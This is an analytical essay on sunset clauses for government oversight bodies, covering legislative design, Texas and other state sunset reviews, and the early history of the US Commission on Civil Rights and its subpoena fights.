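# Sunset clauses for independent oversight bodies that can compel information

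## What sunset clauses do and what oversight bodies can demand

A sunset clause ends a law, a power or a public body at a set date or event unless the legislature renews it. Legislatures attach such clauses to tax breaks, emergency powers and surveillance laws, and also to watchdogs, the bodies that audit, investigate or advise on what other parts of government do. The US Congress has set end dates for a civil rights commission, the law under which independent counsels investigated presidents, the inspector general for Afghan reconstruction and the committee that tracked pandemic spending. Some current bills on artificial intelligence also include end dates.

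When a legislature creates an oversight body, it gives that body the power to demand records, and sometimes a say over money, before anyone has seen how the body will use it. An end date guarantees that this decision will be reviewed. It also gives the people under investigation a scheduled chance to get rid of the investigator, possibly without having to win a vote.

### Dates, events and reviews

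The simplest sunset clause sets a calendar date or a number of years. In *Federal Sunset Proposals*, McMurtry (2002) traced what may be the first federal example of the modern idea to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which ended each advisory committee after two years unless a statute set another term or the committee was formally renewed. An event-tied sunset is triggered by a specified event, such as the final payment from a fund, the opening of a facility, or the submission of a report. The Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission had to close 60 days after it submitted its final report.

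Jacob Straus, who reviewed the statutes of 168 temporary commissions for the Congressional Research Service's *Designing Congressional Commissions* (2022), notes that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices can take six months or more. If a commission must end on a fixed date, these months reduce its working time, so an official who dislikes it can cut that time further by being slow to name its members. Tying the end to an event avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide whether the event has happened. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* sorts event-tied clauses by how much legal certainty they offer; its "formal" kind relies on a public authority and an official source of law.

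A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause because it only requires someone to evaluate a law or body by a set date. The law or body continues even if the evaluation is damning or never appears. McMurtry describes the typical sunset measure as combining a threat of elimination, which forces the legislature to act, with a framework for reviewing past performance. If a law sets an expiry date but doesn't require a review, legislators vote on whatever evidence is available. A standing body has no expiry date and continues until a law abolishes it.

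### Who has to pass a law

If the legislature does nothing, a permanent statute continues and a temporary one expires. That is their only difference in legal form, but the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that it matters a great deal because passing anything through Congress is so hard. A bill needs a majority in the House, in practice usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses to override a veto.

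Opponents of a standing body must get a repeal past all of those hurdles to abolish it, while supporters of an expiring body must get a renewal past the same hurdles to keep it. A House majority, 41 senators, or a president whose veto will hold can therefore protect a standing body by blocking its repeal, or end an expiring one by blocking its renewal. A lapse (expiry because no renewal passed in time) doesn't require a vote against the body. The renewal bill can die in committee or be delayed by an unrelated dispute.

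In the First Congress, some members thought an expiry date on the Impost Act, a revenue law, was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal it. Elbridge Gerry answered that without an expiry date the president or a single house could block the repeal, and James Madison's proposal for a sunset won. An expiry date protects taxpayers by making a tax easier to end, but for a body that oversees the executive, it lets the president veto the renewal of the body investigating his own officials.

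The end date also changes when political fights over a body happen. Gersen separates the effort of enacting a law from the effort of maintaining it, which its supporters do by resisting repeal and amendment. If a law will expire in three years anyway, its opponents have little reason to try to repeal it in the second. Early repeals do occur (Congress repealed the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 after three years of a five-year term), but Gersen found them relatively rare. A short-term body may therefore face little opposition for some years and then a concentrated fight when its term ends. A ten-year body looks permanent to nearly everyone at first, and Gersen expects interest groups to lobby as if it were. He finds that temporary laws shift effort to the expiry year and onto a later legislature, but not that they take more effort overall.

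A permanent oversight body can lose its staff even while its statute remains in force, because all discretionary federal spending needs a new appropriation every year. Such spending was about a third of the budget when Gersen wrote, and he considers annual appropriations functionally similar to temporary legislation.

### What a body can demand, and what follows a refusal

An oversight body usually gets information from government agencies by making a binding request. The Commission on Care, which studied veterans' health care, could "secure directly from any Federal agency" the information it thought necessary, and its statute said that the agency head "shall furnish" it. But such statutes typically name no means of enforcement, as Straus points out, and a commission may have no recourse against an agency that ignores its request.

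The remaining options are publicity and help from someone more powerful. Congress told the Commission on Wartime Contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan to notify the responsible committees whenever it could not obtain documents or testimony. Another veterans' commission had to report every 30 days on how far the Secretary of Veterans Affairs and other department heads were cooperating. Inspectors general, who audit and investigate their own departments, work in a similar way. The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles them to their department's records, and if an official refuses, they report the refusal to the department's head and to Congress. All of these arrangements depend on a committee that cares enough to act, and a committee whose majority belongs to the president's party may not.

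To compel information from companies, contractors and private citizens, an oversight body needs the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. If the recipient refuses, the body or the Justice Department on its behalf must ask a federal court to order compliance. The recipient can then argue that the demand is too broad or outside the body's authority, and risks punishment for contempt only by defying the judge's order. This process can take months, or years with appeals, so a company facing a body with eighteen months left can try to litigate until the body expires.

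Congress rarely grants subpoena power. Straus identified only 12 congressional commissions created since 1989 that had it, including the 9/11 Commission, and he suggests that legislators fear unelected people would misuse it. Congress also limits the power it does grant. The National Gambling Impact Study Commission could subpoena documents but could not compel witnesses to testify. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission needed the agreement of at least one member appointed by the minority party to issue a subpoena. Inspectors general can subpoena documents from outsiders but must use other means to get them from federal agencies, and most cannot compel outsiders to testify.

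### From advice to control over money

Most temporary commissions have no control over money. They report and recommend, and usually lack the power to carry out their own recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2017). There are several levels of power between issuing a report that nobody has to read and controlling a payment, and they are easy to confuse.

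The Inspector General Act defines terms for the dollar amounts in audit findings. A "questioned cost" is spending that an auditor challenges because it appears to break a law or contract, lacks supporting records, or was unnecessary or unreasonable. If an agency paid a builder $10 million and the builder has receipts for only $8 million, the other $2 million is a questioned cost. If the agency's managers agree that the government should not be charged for it, it becomes a "disallowed cost". "Funds put to better use" are funds the agency could use better in future by following the auditor's recommendation, such as $3 million set aside for a warehouse it does not need.

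Managers decide whether any money moves as a result of either label. Inspectors general publish the totals in their regular reports to Congress. These can run to billions of dollars, but they measure what auditors challenged or proposed, which may be far more than the government recovers or saves.

A withholding recommendation goes further by formally advising a payer to stop, suspend or refuse a payment. A named official must then accept or reject the advice. Only a binding hold removes that choice, and such holds are uncommon. Federal contracting has one such hold. When a losing bidder files a timely protest with the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, the law generally stops the agency from going ahead with the contract until the office rules. Even then, the agency can override the stay with a written finding, for instance that urgent circumstances prevent it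 from waiting.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits when the executive can follow advice to withhold money. A president who wants to cancel appropriated money must propose the cancellation to Congress. He may hold the money for up to 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the proposal, and must then release it unless Congress has passed a law approving the cancellation. He may also delay spending within a fiscal year, but only for narrow reasons such as contingencies or savings from more efficient operation. The head of the Government Accountability Office can report violations and sue for release of the money. An agency can still refuse to pay a contractor who has broken the terms of a contract, because the appropriation remains available for its purpose. An agency can therefore often act on its own authority when advised to stop paying a particular builder, but stopping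 a whole programme generally requires Congress to agree.

### The case for laws that expire

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for sunset clauses in *Federalist* 26, where he defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for no more than two years at a time. He argued that the rule would oblige legislators to deliberate on the army at least every two years and vote in front of their constituents, and would give the opposition a regular chance to warn the public. Gersen doubts part of this argument, asking why a later legislature would fail to repeal a policy that is plainly against the public interest. Lawmakers may also examine a bill less carefully because they know it is temporary.

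The modern idea of the sunset clause owes much to the political scientist Theodore Lowi, who proposed a "tenure of statutes" act in his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*. In a later letter, *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, he recalled that the reform group Common Cause gave the proposal the name "sunset", and that its new supporters wanted efficiency and smaller government. Lowi himself wanted to fix vague statutes, which leave agencies and interest groups to bargain over what the law means. He expected about ten years of use to show where a statute was unclear, and the approaching expiry to force a revision. This approach suits oversight bodies rather well. A statute may grant access to "relevant" records, and after a decade of refusals, legislators can see which records agencies treat as irrelevant and clarify the clause when they renew it.

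McMurtry's history gives an older reason than Lowi's. William O. Douglas, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt that every agency be abolished within ten years of its creation, because otherwise the industries it regulated would capture it. By Douglas's account, Roosevelt laughed and did nothing. Capture is a danger for oversight bodies too, but an expiry date only helps if the legislature can tell a captured body from an independent one, and whoever has captured a body will lobby to renew it.

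Gersen's own argument for temporary laws is that legislators can learn before the renewal date. They know at least as much then as they did at the start, so when the first decision has a good chance of being wrong, deciding in stages makes them more likely to reach the right policy. When the first decision was probably right, an expiry date helps little, and legislators must pass the law again, which gives opponents another chance to fight it. The argument therefore favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, where public alarm may be too high now or may have been too low for years. Gersen adds that repeated renewals discipline lobbyists, because legislators can punish a group that misled them last time.

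A legislature may be unsure whether the danger a watchdog monitors will last, or whether the watchdog monitors it well. If the danger will clearly last, only the second doubt remains, and an evaluation might settle it without putting the whole function at risk. This distinction seems to be the central issue for most of the bodies considered here.

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation*, the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás treats temporary law as a way to test rules within a set time and on a small scale. In a 2015 article, she argued that regulators who cannot make informed predictions about an innovative product should consider temporary rules that they can test and review systematically. She is more concerned about the quality of the tests in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), where she contends that poor design limits the internal validity of legal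 experiments, meaning how confidently researchers can attribute a result to the rule itself. A national watchdog is hard to test by experiment because there is only one, and there is no matching country without it for comparison.

### The case against

The learning argument is weak because legislators may not use what they learn. Kysar (2011) rejects the claim that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or flexibility. Gersen's examples are mixed. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, but let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Some renewals rewrite a statute at length, as the 1986 law on cleaning up toxic sites did, and others change only the date. Gersen concludes that Congress doesn't renew laws automatically, but doesn't automatically act on new evidence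 either. That is fair, but it shows only that the learning benefit is possible.

The expiry date can also distort the evidence about whether a law works. If people expect a law to expire soon, they will put off the burdensome changes it requires, so it looks less effective than it would have as a permanent law. Gersen notes that a legislature may therefore end a law precisely when it should extend it. He had private firms in mind, but an agency under investigation has the same reason to wait. It can answer letters slowly and leave recommendations open until the watchdog closes, so the watchdog has few results to show when it comes up for renewal.

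Each renewal gives interested parties a chance to lobby for changes and legislators a chance to extract something in return. McMurtry cites a 1990 study that listed intensive lobbying among the reasons some states dropped their scheduled reviews of agencies. Gersen is not convinced that expiry dates increase lobbying overall, because a temporary law is worth less to a group than a permanent one. If a law is worth *v* a year to a group, and the group values each later year at a fraction *δ* of the year before, a permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*). With *δ* at 0.9, that comes to 10*v*, while a three-year law is worth *v* + 0.9*v* + 0.81*v*, or 2.71*v*. The group should therefore spend less on lobbying for the three-year law. But a temporary law also costs less to obtain, which brings in smaller groups that could not have afforded a permanent one, and Gersen leaves the net effect open.

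His model is about groups that want a law. For an agency or company that wants to be free of a watchdog, bargaining probably matters more than the total amount of lobbying. Supporters of an expiring body need votes by a deadline, and the easiest thing to trade for them is one of the body's powers, so the body can be renewed without its subpoena power.

Expiry dates do, however, help controversial laws to pass, because they assure critics that the measure will not be permanent (Westminster Foundation for Democracy, 2022). Kouroutakis (2020), in *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority*, likewise sees a place for them where a new authority is controversial because it may distort the separation of powers. A body that can demand records from the executive often fits that description, and sometimes it can be created only with an expiry date.

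### How term length adds up

If each renewal independently succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance that a body survives to just before year 30 is 0.9 raised to the number of renewals due by then.

| Term | Renewals before year 30 | All bodies at 0.9 | Half at 1.0, half at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9 | 0.9⁹ = 39% | 57% |
| 7 years | 4 | 0.9⁴ = 66% | 70% |
| 12 years | 2 | 0.9² = 81% | 82% |

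With a 90% chance of winning each renewal, a body on a three-year term would more likely than not be gone within 30 years. A body on a twelve-year term would have an 81% chance of surviving that long. To match it, the three-year body would need a nearly 98% chance of winning each renewal.

Real renewals are not independent of one another. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply without the temporary one, and past votes help to predict later ones. A body that has been renewed once will therefore often be renewed again. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the effect. It assumes that half the bodies have safe majorities and are always renewed, while the other half are renewed 80% of the time. The average at the first renewal is still 90%, but the three-year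 figure rises from 39% to 57% because the bodies that get through the early renewals are mostly the safe ones. Short terms still do worst, but by a smaller margin.

These calculations leave out other possibilities. Congress can revive a body after it lapses, or renew it but strip its powers. Standing bodies can also be repealed. If the chance of repeal is 1% each year, a standing body has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, compared with 81% for the twelve-year body if nobody tries to repeal that one mid-term. A legislature or president can also defund a body, or leave its seats vacant until it has too few members to act, without changing the statute.

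### Five questions

Whether an end date helped or harmed a particular watchdog depends on details that the word "sunset" hides. Five questions bring them out:

1. What ends the body: a date, an event, or only a repeal?
2. What can it demand, from whom, and what follows a refusal?
3. What can it do about money: report, question a cost, recommend withholding, or impose a hold?
4. What happened at the expiry: a clean renewal, a renewal with changed powers, or a lapse?
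5. What did the public gain or lose, compared with a standing body or with no body at all?

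## Scheduled agency reviews in Texas and other states

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within five years. These laws set scheduled expiry dates for long lists of agencies. Most of the agencies license occupations or regulate businesses, and only a few investigate other parts of government, so the lessons apply only indirectly to watchdogs. But the states have held hundreds of renewals under broadly similar rules, so researchers can count the outcomes.

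### How the laws spread and why some states dropped them

Four states adopted sunset laws in 1976, 19 more in 1977 and the remaining adopters by 1981, according to Mark Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994). Most followed a model bill from Common Cause. States that usually adopted new policies early tended to be slower to adopt sunset laws, though the correlations were modest (−0.36 and −0.32) and appeared on only two of Daniels's three indices. An earlier study by Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson had found that adopters tended to have large bureaucracies, little party conflict and less professional legislatures. A legislature that meets for a few months with hardly any staff has trouble supervising permanent agencies, and a schedule of expiry dates must have looked like an easy way to do it.

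The reviews turned out to be a lot of work. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey, which Daniels summarises, found that 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. Except for Illinois, these states had legislatures with little capacity for intensive evaluation. States had adopted sunset laws because they lacked this capacity, and the same lack made the laws hard to keep up. Kearney thought some states might also have found other ways to supervise their agencies.

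Terminations also seem to have slowed quickly. Common Cause counted 271 boards and agencies terminated in the first six years, and Kearney's total in January 1989 was about 325. If the two counts are comparable, the states ended about five times as many bodies in the first six years as in the next six or seven. Florida had ended 90 agencies under its law but created 104 new ones.

By 2002 only about 20 states had active sunset laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Sunset Commission for the Federal Government*. Other counts are higher because they include states that attach expiry dates to individual statutes or have dormant programmes. The trend may since have reversed, as the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that broad review requirements have become more popular over the last two decades.

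### A Texas review from start to finish

Texas passed its Sunset Act in 1977 and now has 134 entities on the schedule. Most have an expiry date in their own statutes, typically 12 years after the last renewal. The Sunset Advisory Commission, an agency of the legislature, runs the reviews, and the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. By September 1 of the odd-numbered year before its expiry year, the agency files a self-evaluation. It has to address criteria in the Sunset Act, such as how well it handles complaints, how far it duplicates other agencies, and whether a less restrictive method would protect the public adequately. It also lists every report that the law makes it write and assesses whether each is still needed.
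2. The commission's staff examine the agency and take comments from the public and from the people it regulates. Comments at this stage are confidential, and the staff don't pass them on even to the commission's members. The staff then publish a report with recommendations.
3. The commission holds a public hearing, where the staff present their report, the agency responds and anyone may testify.
4. At a second meeting, the 12 members vote on what to recommend. The lieutenant governor appoints five senators and one member of the public, and the speaker of the House appoints five representatives and one member of the public. The public members cannot be lobbyists for a profession or entity connected with an agency under review, or work in a business that such an agency regulates.
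5. The commission has a bill drafted for the legislature's next regular session, which comes every two years. Legislators can amend the bill as they like, and the governor can veto it. They can renew the agency for at most 12 years.
6. If no bill becomes law, the agency's term ends, but it may keep operating for up to a year with its full powers while it closes its affairs. After that its rules expire, and its records go to the state comptroller or to another agency that the governor chooses.

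In 2025 the legislature used this default to end the Texas Lottery Commission, declining to pass either of two bills to continue it. Reviewers had criticised the commission for playing a passive role in critical functions. A separate law moved the lottery to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation and will end the lottery itself in September 2029 unless the legislature acts again. A review in 2020–21 had found that decades of taking on new or troubled programmes had stretched the department's ability to absorb more.

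A majority of the commission's members can issue a subpoena for testimony or documents. Its staff may attend an agency's closed meetings and read its files, including communications with its lawyers, and the Sunset Act overrides any other state law that would limit this access. The commission can recommend how much funding a programme should get, but cannot withhold any. The fixed terms apply to the agencies it reviews.

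Some of those agencies are themselves watchdogs, including the Commission on Jail Standards, the independent ombudsman for juvenile justice and the Texas Ethics Commission, which enforces campaign finance and lobbying rules. Legislators are among the people the Ethics Commission polices, so an expiry date would let them abolish it by doing nothing. But the state constitution created the commission, and constitutional agencies are exempt from abolition under the Sunset Act, so it is reviewed but does not expire, unlike most other agencies. In its latest review, the commission was told to plan its computer projects better and monitor a contract more closely. Its next review is in 2037.

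The criteria could also be hard for some watchdogs to meet. For occupational licensing, the Sunset Act defines the public interest as protection from "a present and recognizable harm" and excludes "speculative threats". That is a reasonable test for a guard dog trainer's licence, which Texas has abolished, but a body that exists to prevent rare disasters would struggle to pass the same test in years when nothing goes wrong.

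### What the Texas totals measure

The commission reports carrying out 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and consolidated 54 more, so about 7% of reviews led to abolition and another 9% to a merger or transfer. The share of agencies abolished or consolidated is higher, because many agencies have been reviewed several times. Outright abolition has become uncommon, with only four cases in the eight years after Mulverhill (2017) reported a total of 38 for the state comptroller in *The Texas Sunset Review Process*.

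The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission puts the savings and revenue gains since 1985 at $1.1 billion, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission. These are mostly forecasts. An older list of questions and answers from the commission says it estimates the effect of its recommendations from fiscal notes, the official projections of a bill's costs or savings. For 2025, the commission claims $135 million in net savings over the next five years. Nearly all of the projected savings come from one requirement, that the prison department place inmates in rehabilitation programmes sooner, which commission staff estimated would save more than $147 million. The state auditor may check whether agencies carried out the commission's management recommendations, but the Sunset Act doesn't require anyone to check whether the projected savings occurred.

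Even on these figures, the returns are falling. The older document reported gains of $945.6 million between 1982 and 2013 against costs of $37.2 million, or about $25 for each dollar spent. Today's ratio implies total costs of around $65 million. If the two series are comparable (they start three years apart and the commission may have changed its methods), the commission has gained roughly $5 or $6 for each extra dollar spent since 2013. That would still be a good return if the forecasts are right and legislators would not have made the same changes anyway.

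### Evidence from other states

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) gives the widest recent count of agency survival. The study, written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, gathered the results of 505 reviews in 11 states and found that 104 boards or laws (21%) had ended.

| State | Years | Reviews | Boards or laws ended |
|---|---|---|---|
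| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 (29%) |
| Texas | 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 (18%) |
| Maryland | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 (6%) |
| Nevada | 2012 | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| Oklahoma | 2012 | 21 | 2 (10%) |
| Six other states | 2007–2014 | 55 | 3 (5%) |

Ohio dominates the total because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. The share falls to about 11% without Ohio, and to 7% without Ohio and Texas. Baugus and Bose chose the states to represent the main kinds of review, not at random, and the years differ from state to state. They also had no comparison group, so the count cannot show how many of these boards would have closed without a sunset law. In a sample of 15 outcomes, which they call unscientific, seven bodies survived with significant changes or recommendations, five survived without any, two closed and one decision was put off.

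Estimates of how sunset laws affect spending depend on how the states are compared. Baugus and Bose quote a simple comparison of averages from Waller's 2009 economics dissertation, *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*. In that comparison, states with sunset laws spent slightly less than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Waller concluded overall, from data on state spending and employment, that sunset programmes do reduce spending while increasing the services provided. He attributed the gain to legislators' oversight of officials, not to the closure of obsolete agencies, and found it most strongly in states with comprehensive reviews. Those states may already have been keener than others to control spending, though, which would exaggerate the effect.

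If Waller is right, most of the benefit comes from the review, and a review clause might deliver it without putting the agency at risk of termination. Baugus and Bose would disagree, since they think agencies accept changes only because termination is a real possibility. This is hard to settle with state data, because the states' programmes generally combine a review with an expiry date.

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt made much larger claims in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. According to Quandt's summary in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, they found that adopting a sunset law was associated with a rise of about 27% in real economic output per person within ten years. The study used data from 1963 to 2022, according to *New Research*, an announcement from the Cicero Institute, the policy group where Quandt works. One method compared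 the change in output after a state adopted a sunset law with the change over the same years in states without one. Another built a "synthetic" version of each state, a weighted blend of other states that had followed the same path before adoption.

I am sceptical of the 27% figure. It implies an extra 2.4% of growth a year for a decade, which would roughly double a typical state's growth rate, and it is hard to see how reviewing boards of barbers and accountants could do that. Oil is another possible explanation. Alaska adopted its law in 1977, the year oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Texas, Louisiana and Oklahoma adopted theirs during an oil boom. Quandt reports that the average effect shrank meaningfully when the study excluded poorly matched states, and that the estimates for some groups of adopters were negative. He interprets the gains as a one-time clearing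 of a backlog, which at least fits the early burst of closures that Common Cause counted.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all fifty states, found that sunset provisions were the most effective review procedure for reducing regulation. Here too, states that want less regulation may be more likely to adopt these provisions. None of these studies measured whether a body became more or less willing to challenge powerful people, which is the outcome that matters most for a watchdog.

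### Expiry as a bargaining tool

Baugus and Bose first suspected that sunset reviews mainly help legislators extract favours from professions afraid of losing their boards. They could not test this directly, so they looked at who sat on the committees that make the decisions. Of the 25 states with usable information, five had committees more partisan than the legislature as a whole and four involved legislative leaders, but only one had both. They settled on a different explanation, that an expiry date gives the legislature a believable threat against a single board. Once an agency exists, the governor runs it from day to day, and it drifts towards the governor's preferences. The legislature can threaten to cut the whole department's budget, but nobody expects it to do so over one small board.

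The threat of abolition also makes agencies answer legislators' questions. Baugus and Bose cite Texas senator Carl Parker, who said that legislators had little chance of getting answers about an agency's operations unless the agency needed their votes to survive. This pressure may be healthy for a licensing board, but it threatens the independence of a body that has to report findings legislators won't like.

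Because the legislature has to pass a bill to keep an agency, interest groups as well as legislators can use that bill to advance proposals that might fail on their own. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests use these "must pass" Sunset bills to expand government, and it wants to repeal the parts of the Sunset Act that force a vote.

The Texas Medical Board, which licenses and disciplines the state's doctors, was due to expire in 2017 along with several smaller agencies. In May a group of conservative House members blocked a bill to postpone the expiry dates by delaying it past a deadline. The Senate had its own version, but Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate, held it back to press the House for two unrelated measures: limits on property taxes and a bill restricting which public bathrooms transgender people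 could use. This gave him leverage because the state could not do without the Medical Board. The regular session ended with no extension, and Governor Greg Abbott called a special session for July. Legislators then extended the agencies to 2019, but the bathroom and property tax bills both failed.

Two years later, in 2019, the legislature failed to renew the Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners. A Sunset bill would have abolished the board and moved its work to the Department of Licensing and Regulation, but the House voted down the final version near the end of the session. The state's plumbing licence law was also due to expire, and plumbers protested. Abbott used his emergency powers, rather than call another special session, to keep the board going until the 2021 session, when the legislature renewed it. He cited the continuing recovery from Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

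The one-year closing period made both crises less severe, because neither board would have closed on its expiry date. But the plumbing board also needed a governor who wanted to save it. If an expiring watchdog were investigating the governor's office, the governor would have little reason to look for emergency powers to save the watchdog.

### Attempts to copy Texas in Washington

McMurtry traces federal sunset proposals to the Congress of 1975–76. Later bills, including a series from Texas congressman Kevin Brady, borrowed the Texas model of a commission that reviews agencies on a schedule. H.R. 489 revived the proposal in 2025.

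Some proposals for a federal sunset commission would have given it more power than the Texas commission has. A 2006 bill from Representative Todd Tiahrt would have fast-tracked the commission's proposals to abolish or reorganise agencies, so that a congressional committee could not stop one by failing to report it within 30 days. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities objected in *Sunset Commission Proposals Would Not Provide "Good Government"* that this could eliminate programmes that Congress would never vote to end through its regular process.

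President Trump applied the idea to regulations in a 2025 executive order, which told agencies to put expiry dates on energy rules. *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day, compares the order to the Texas process. Agencies can extend a rule repeatedly, for up to five years at a time, after taking public comments on its costs and benefits. Unlike in Texas, the executive decides on the renewal, so the order gives legislators no extra leverage over the executive.

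The main practical objection to a federal commission is the workload. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011) reports that critics fear mandatory reauthorizations would overwhelm Congress or lead to perfunctory reviews. They also expect the process to threaten especially programmes for the most vulnerable people. Supporters can reply that Texas manages the workload with staggered dates, a specialist staff and a commission that drafts the bills. Texas averages about 22 reviews every two years and can limit a review to a few topics.

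That addresses the concern about evaluations better than the one about votes. If, say, 400 federal bodies were on the same 12-year cycle, each two-year Congress would have to consider about 67 renewals, most of which would need 60 votes in the Senate. If one in 20 renewals failed because of a delay or an unrelated dispute, about three bodies would lapse in each Congress without a majority voting to end them.

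## The US Commission on Civil Rights

State sunset laws mostly cover licensing boards, whereas the US Commission on Civil Rights investigated voting registrars, state governments and eventually presidents. It began in 1957 with a two-year life and the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. It has never controlled any money, though in 1963 it urged President John F. Kennedy to look for legal authority to withhold federal funds from Mississippi. It also has no enforcement power. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights* explains that it refers complaints to other agencies.

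### Subpoenas with a deadline

President Truman's civil rights committee proposed a permanent commission in 1947, but Congress did not create one. In 1956 the Eisenhower administration asked for a temporary one. An expiry date suited a body that was supposed to study a problem and report on it, and it probably made the plan more acceptable to senators who disliked the idea of federal investigators in the South. The commission needed subpoena power because the proof that officials were keeping Black citizens off the voting rolls lay largely in registration records that those officials held.

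The Civil Rights Act of 1957 gave the commission six members, with no more than three from one party. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hannah et al. v. Larche et al* (1960), it had to investigate sworn allegations that people had lost their right to vote because of colour, race, religion or national origin, study denials of equal protection of the laws, and report to the president and Congress. Its final report was due within two years, and the commission would close 60 days after submitting it. If a witness defied a subpoena, only the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce it.

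The Senate did not confirm the first members until March 1958, a quarter of the way through the commission's two years. The commission held its first hearing that December in Montgomery, Alabama. George Wallace, then a state judge, had impounded the registration records of two counties and refused to hand them over, even after a federal judge ordered him to. He eventually gave them to local grand juries, which let the commission's agents see them. The federal judge acquitted him of contempt in January 1959. The commission's final report was due eight months later.

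Louisiana's attorney general told voting registrars not to answer any of the commission's written questions, according to *The Louisiana Story*. The commission then subpoenaed 18 registrars to a hearing in Shreveport on July 13, 1959, along with 39 Black witnesses. Three days beforehand, the attorney general sued on the registrars' behalf, and a federal court blocked the hearing. The registrars objected that the commission's rules kept their accusers' names secret and did not let them cross-examine witnesses. In *Larche v. Hannah*, District Judge Hunter described the commission as "a temporary agency", and at that point it had about eight weeks left to finish its report.

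The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the commission in June 1960. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the 1957 Act was a valid way to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars racial discrimination in voting. The Court held that Congress had authorised the commission's rules and that they did not violate due process. Registrars had no right to the protections of a trial because the commission only investigated and reported, and could not convict, fine or issue orders to anyone. Time's *Secrecy & Civil Rights* said the ruling had made the commission's subpoena "a powerful weapon" for Black voting rights.

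The commission therefore won broad powers to investigate partly because it had no power to punish. If its findings had automatically cut off a county's federal grants, the registrars would have had a much stronger claim to confront their accusers. A legislature that gives an oversight body binding power to withhold funds should expect courts to require fuller hearings, which a short-lived body may not have time to hold.

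Although the commission won the case, the litigation delayed its hearing by 14 months, to September 1960. The hearing could still take place because Congress had extended the commission for another two years in September 1959, while the case was pending. Under its original two-year term, the commission would have closed by early November 1959, and the registrars would have avoided the hearing by suing.

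### The Mississippi report of April 1963

In autumn 1962, a riot broke out at the University of Mississippi when James Meredith, a Black student, arrived to enrol under a court order. The commission had scheduled a hearing in the state for October. Attorney General Robert Kennedy asked it to postpone while his department pursued a contempt case against Governor Ross Barnett, and the commission eventually cancelled the hearing. It could not easily refuse, because it needed the Attorney General to enforce its subpoenas.

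The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Interim Report of the United States Commission on Civil Rights* (April 16, 1963) relied on more than 100 complaints from Mississippi, the Commission's own investigations and reports from its advisory committee in the state. It found "open and flagrant violation of constitutional guarantees". People had been shot, beaten and attacked by dogs because they tried to vote. Someone had bombed the home of the vice chairman of the state advisory committee, and police had jailed another member and his wife on false charges. Officials who administered federal funds had denied help to children on the brink of starvation. Nine years after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation, Mississippi had taken no step to comply.

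The commission credited the administration with handling individual cases diligently, but argued that the pattern showed no sign of easing. It made three requests:

1. The president should restate his concern and direct people in Mississippi to comply with the Constitution and federal law.
2. He should strengthen efforts to suppress lawlessness and give citizens federal protection when they exercised basic rights.
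3. Congress and the president should consider a law to keep federal funds from any state that persistently defied the Constitution, and the president should explore his existing authority to withhold funds from Mississippi until it complied.

All six commissioners endorsed the report, including two Southerners, Robert Storey of Texas and Robert Rankin of North Carolina, according to Southern School News (1963). They asked the president only to find out what he could lawfully do about the money, which was milder than a formal recommendation to stop a payment.

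The report's financial figures made the proposal look more drastic. The federal government had received $270 million from Mississippi in the 1962 fiscal year and paid out more than $650 million there. The larger figure combined grants to the state with military contracts, construction by the Army's engineers and federal payrolls, and the commission did not break it down. A president could plausibly have attached conditions to a school grant, but far less plausibly have stopped soldiers' pay. The commission's clearest example was a grant of just over $2 million for a jet airport at Jackson. It said the Federal Aviation Agency had approved the money without questioning a plan for separate eating places and restrooms.

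The administration had seen the charges beforehand, and the Justice Department's *Memorandum to the President* (1963), written eight days before the report's date, answered them one by one. It confirmed many of the incidents but described what the government had done about them. After Leflore County stopped its large-scale distribution of surplus food, for instance, four Justice Department lawyers surveyed families and found deplorable conditions. The Agriculture Department then told the county it would distribute food itself if the county did not, and the county resumed distribution. The memorandum disputed the commission's facts about the airport, saying that the aviation agency had no reason to expect segregated facilities and that none of its grants paid for terminals.

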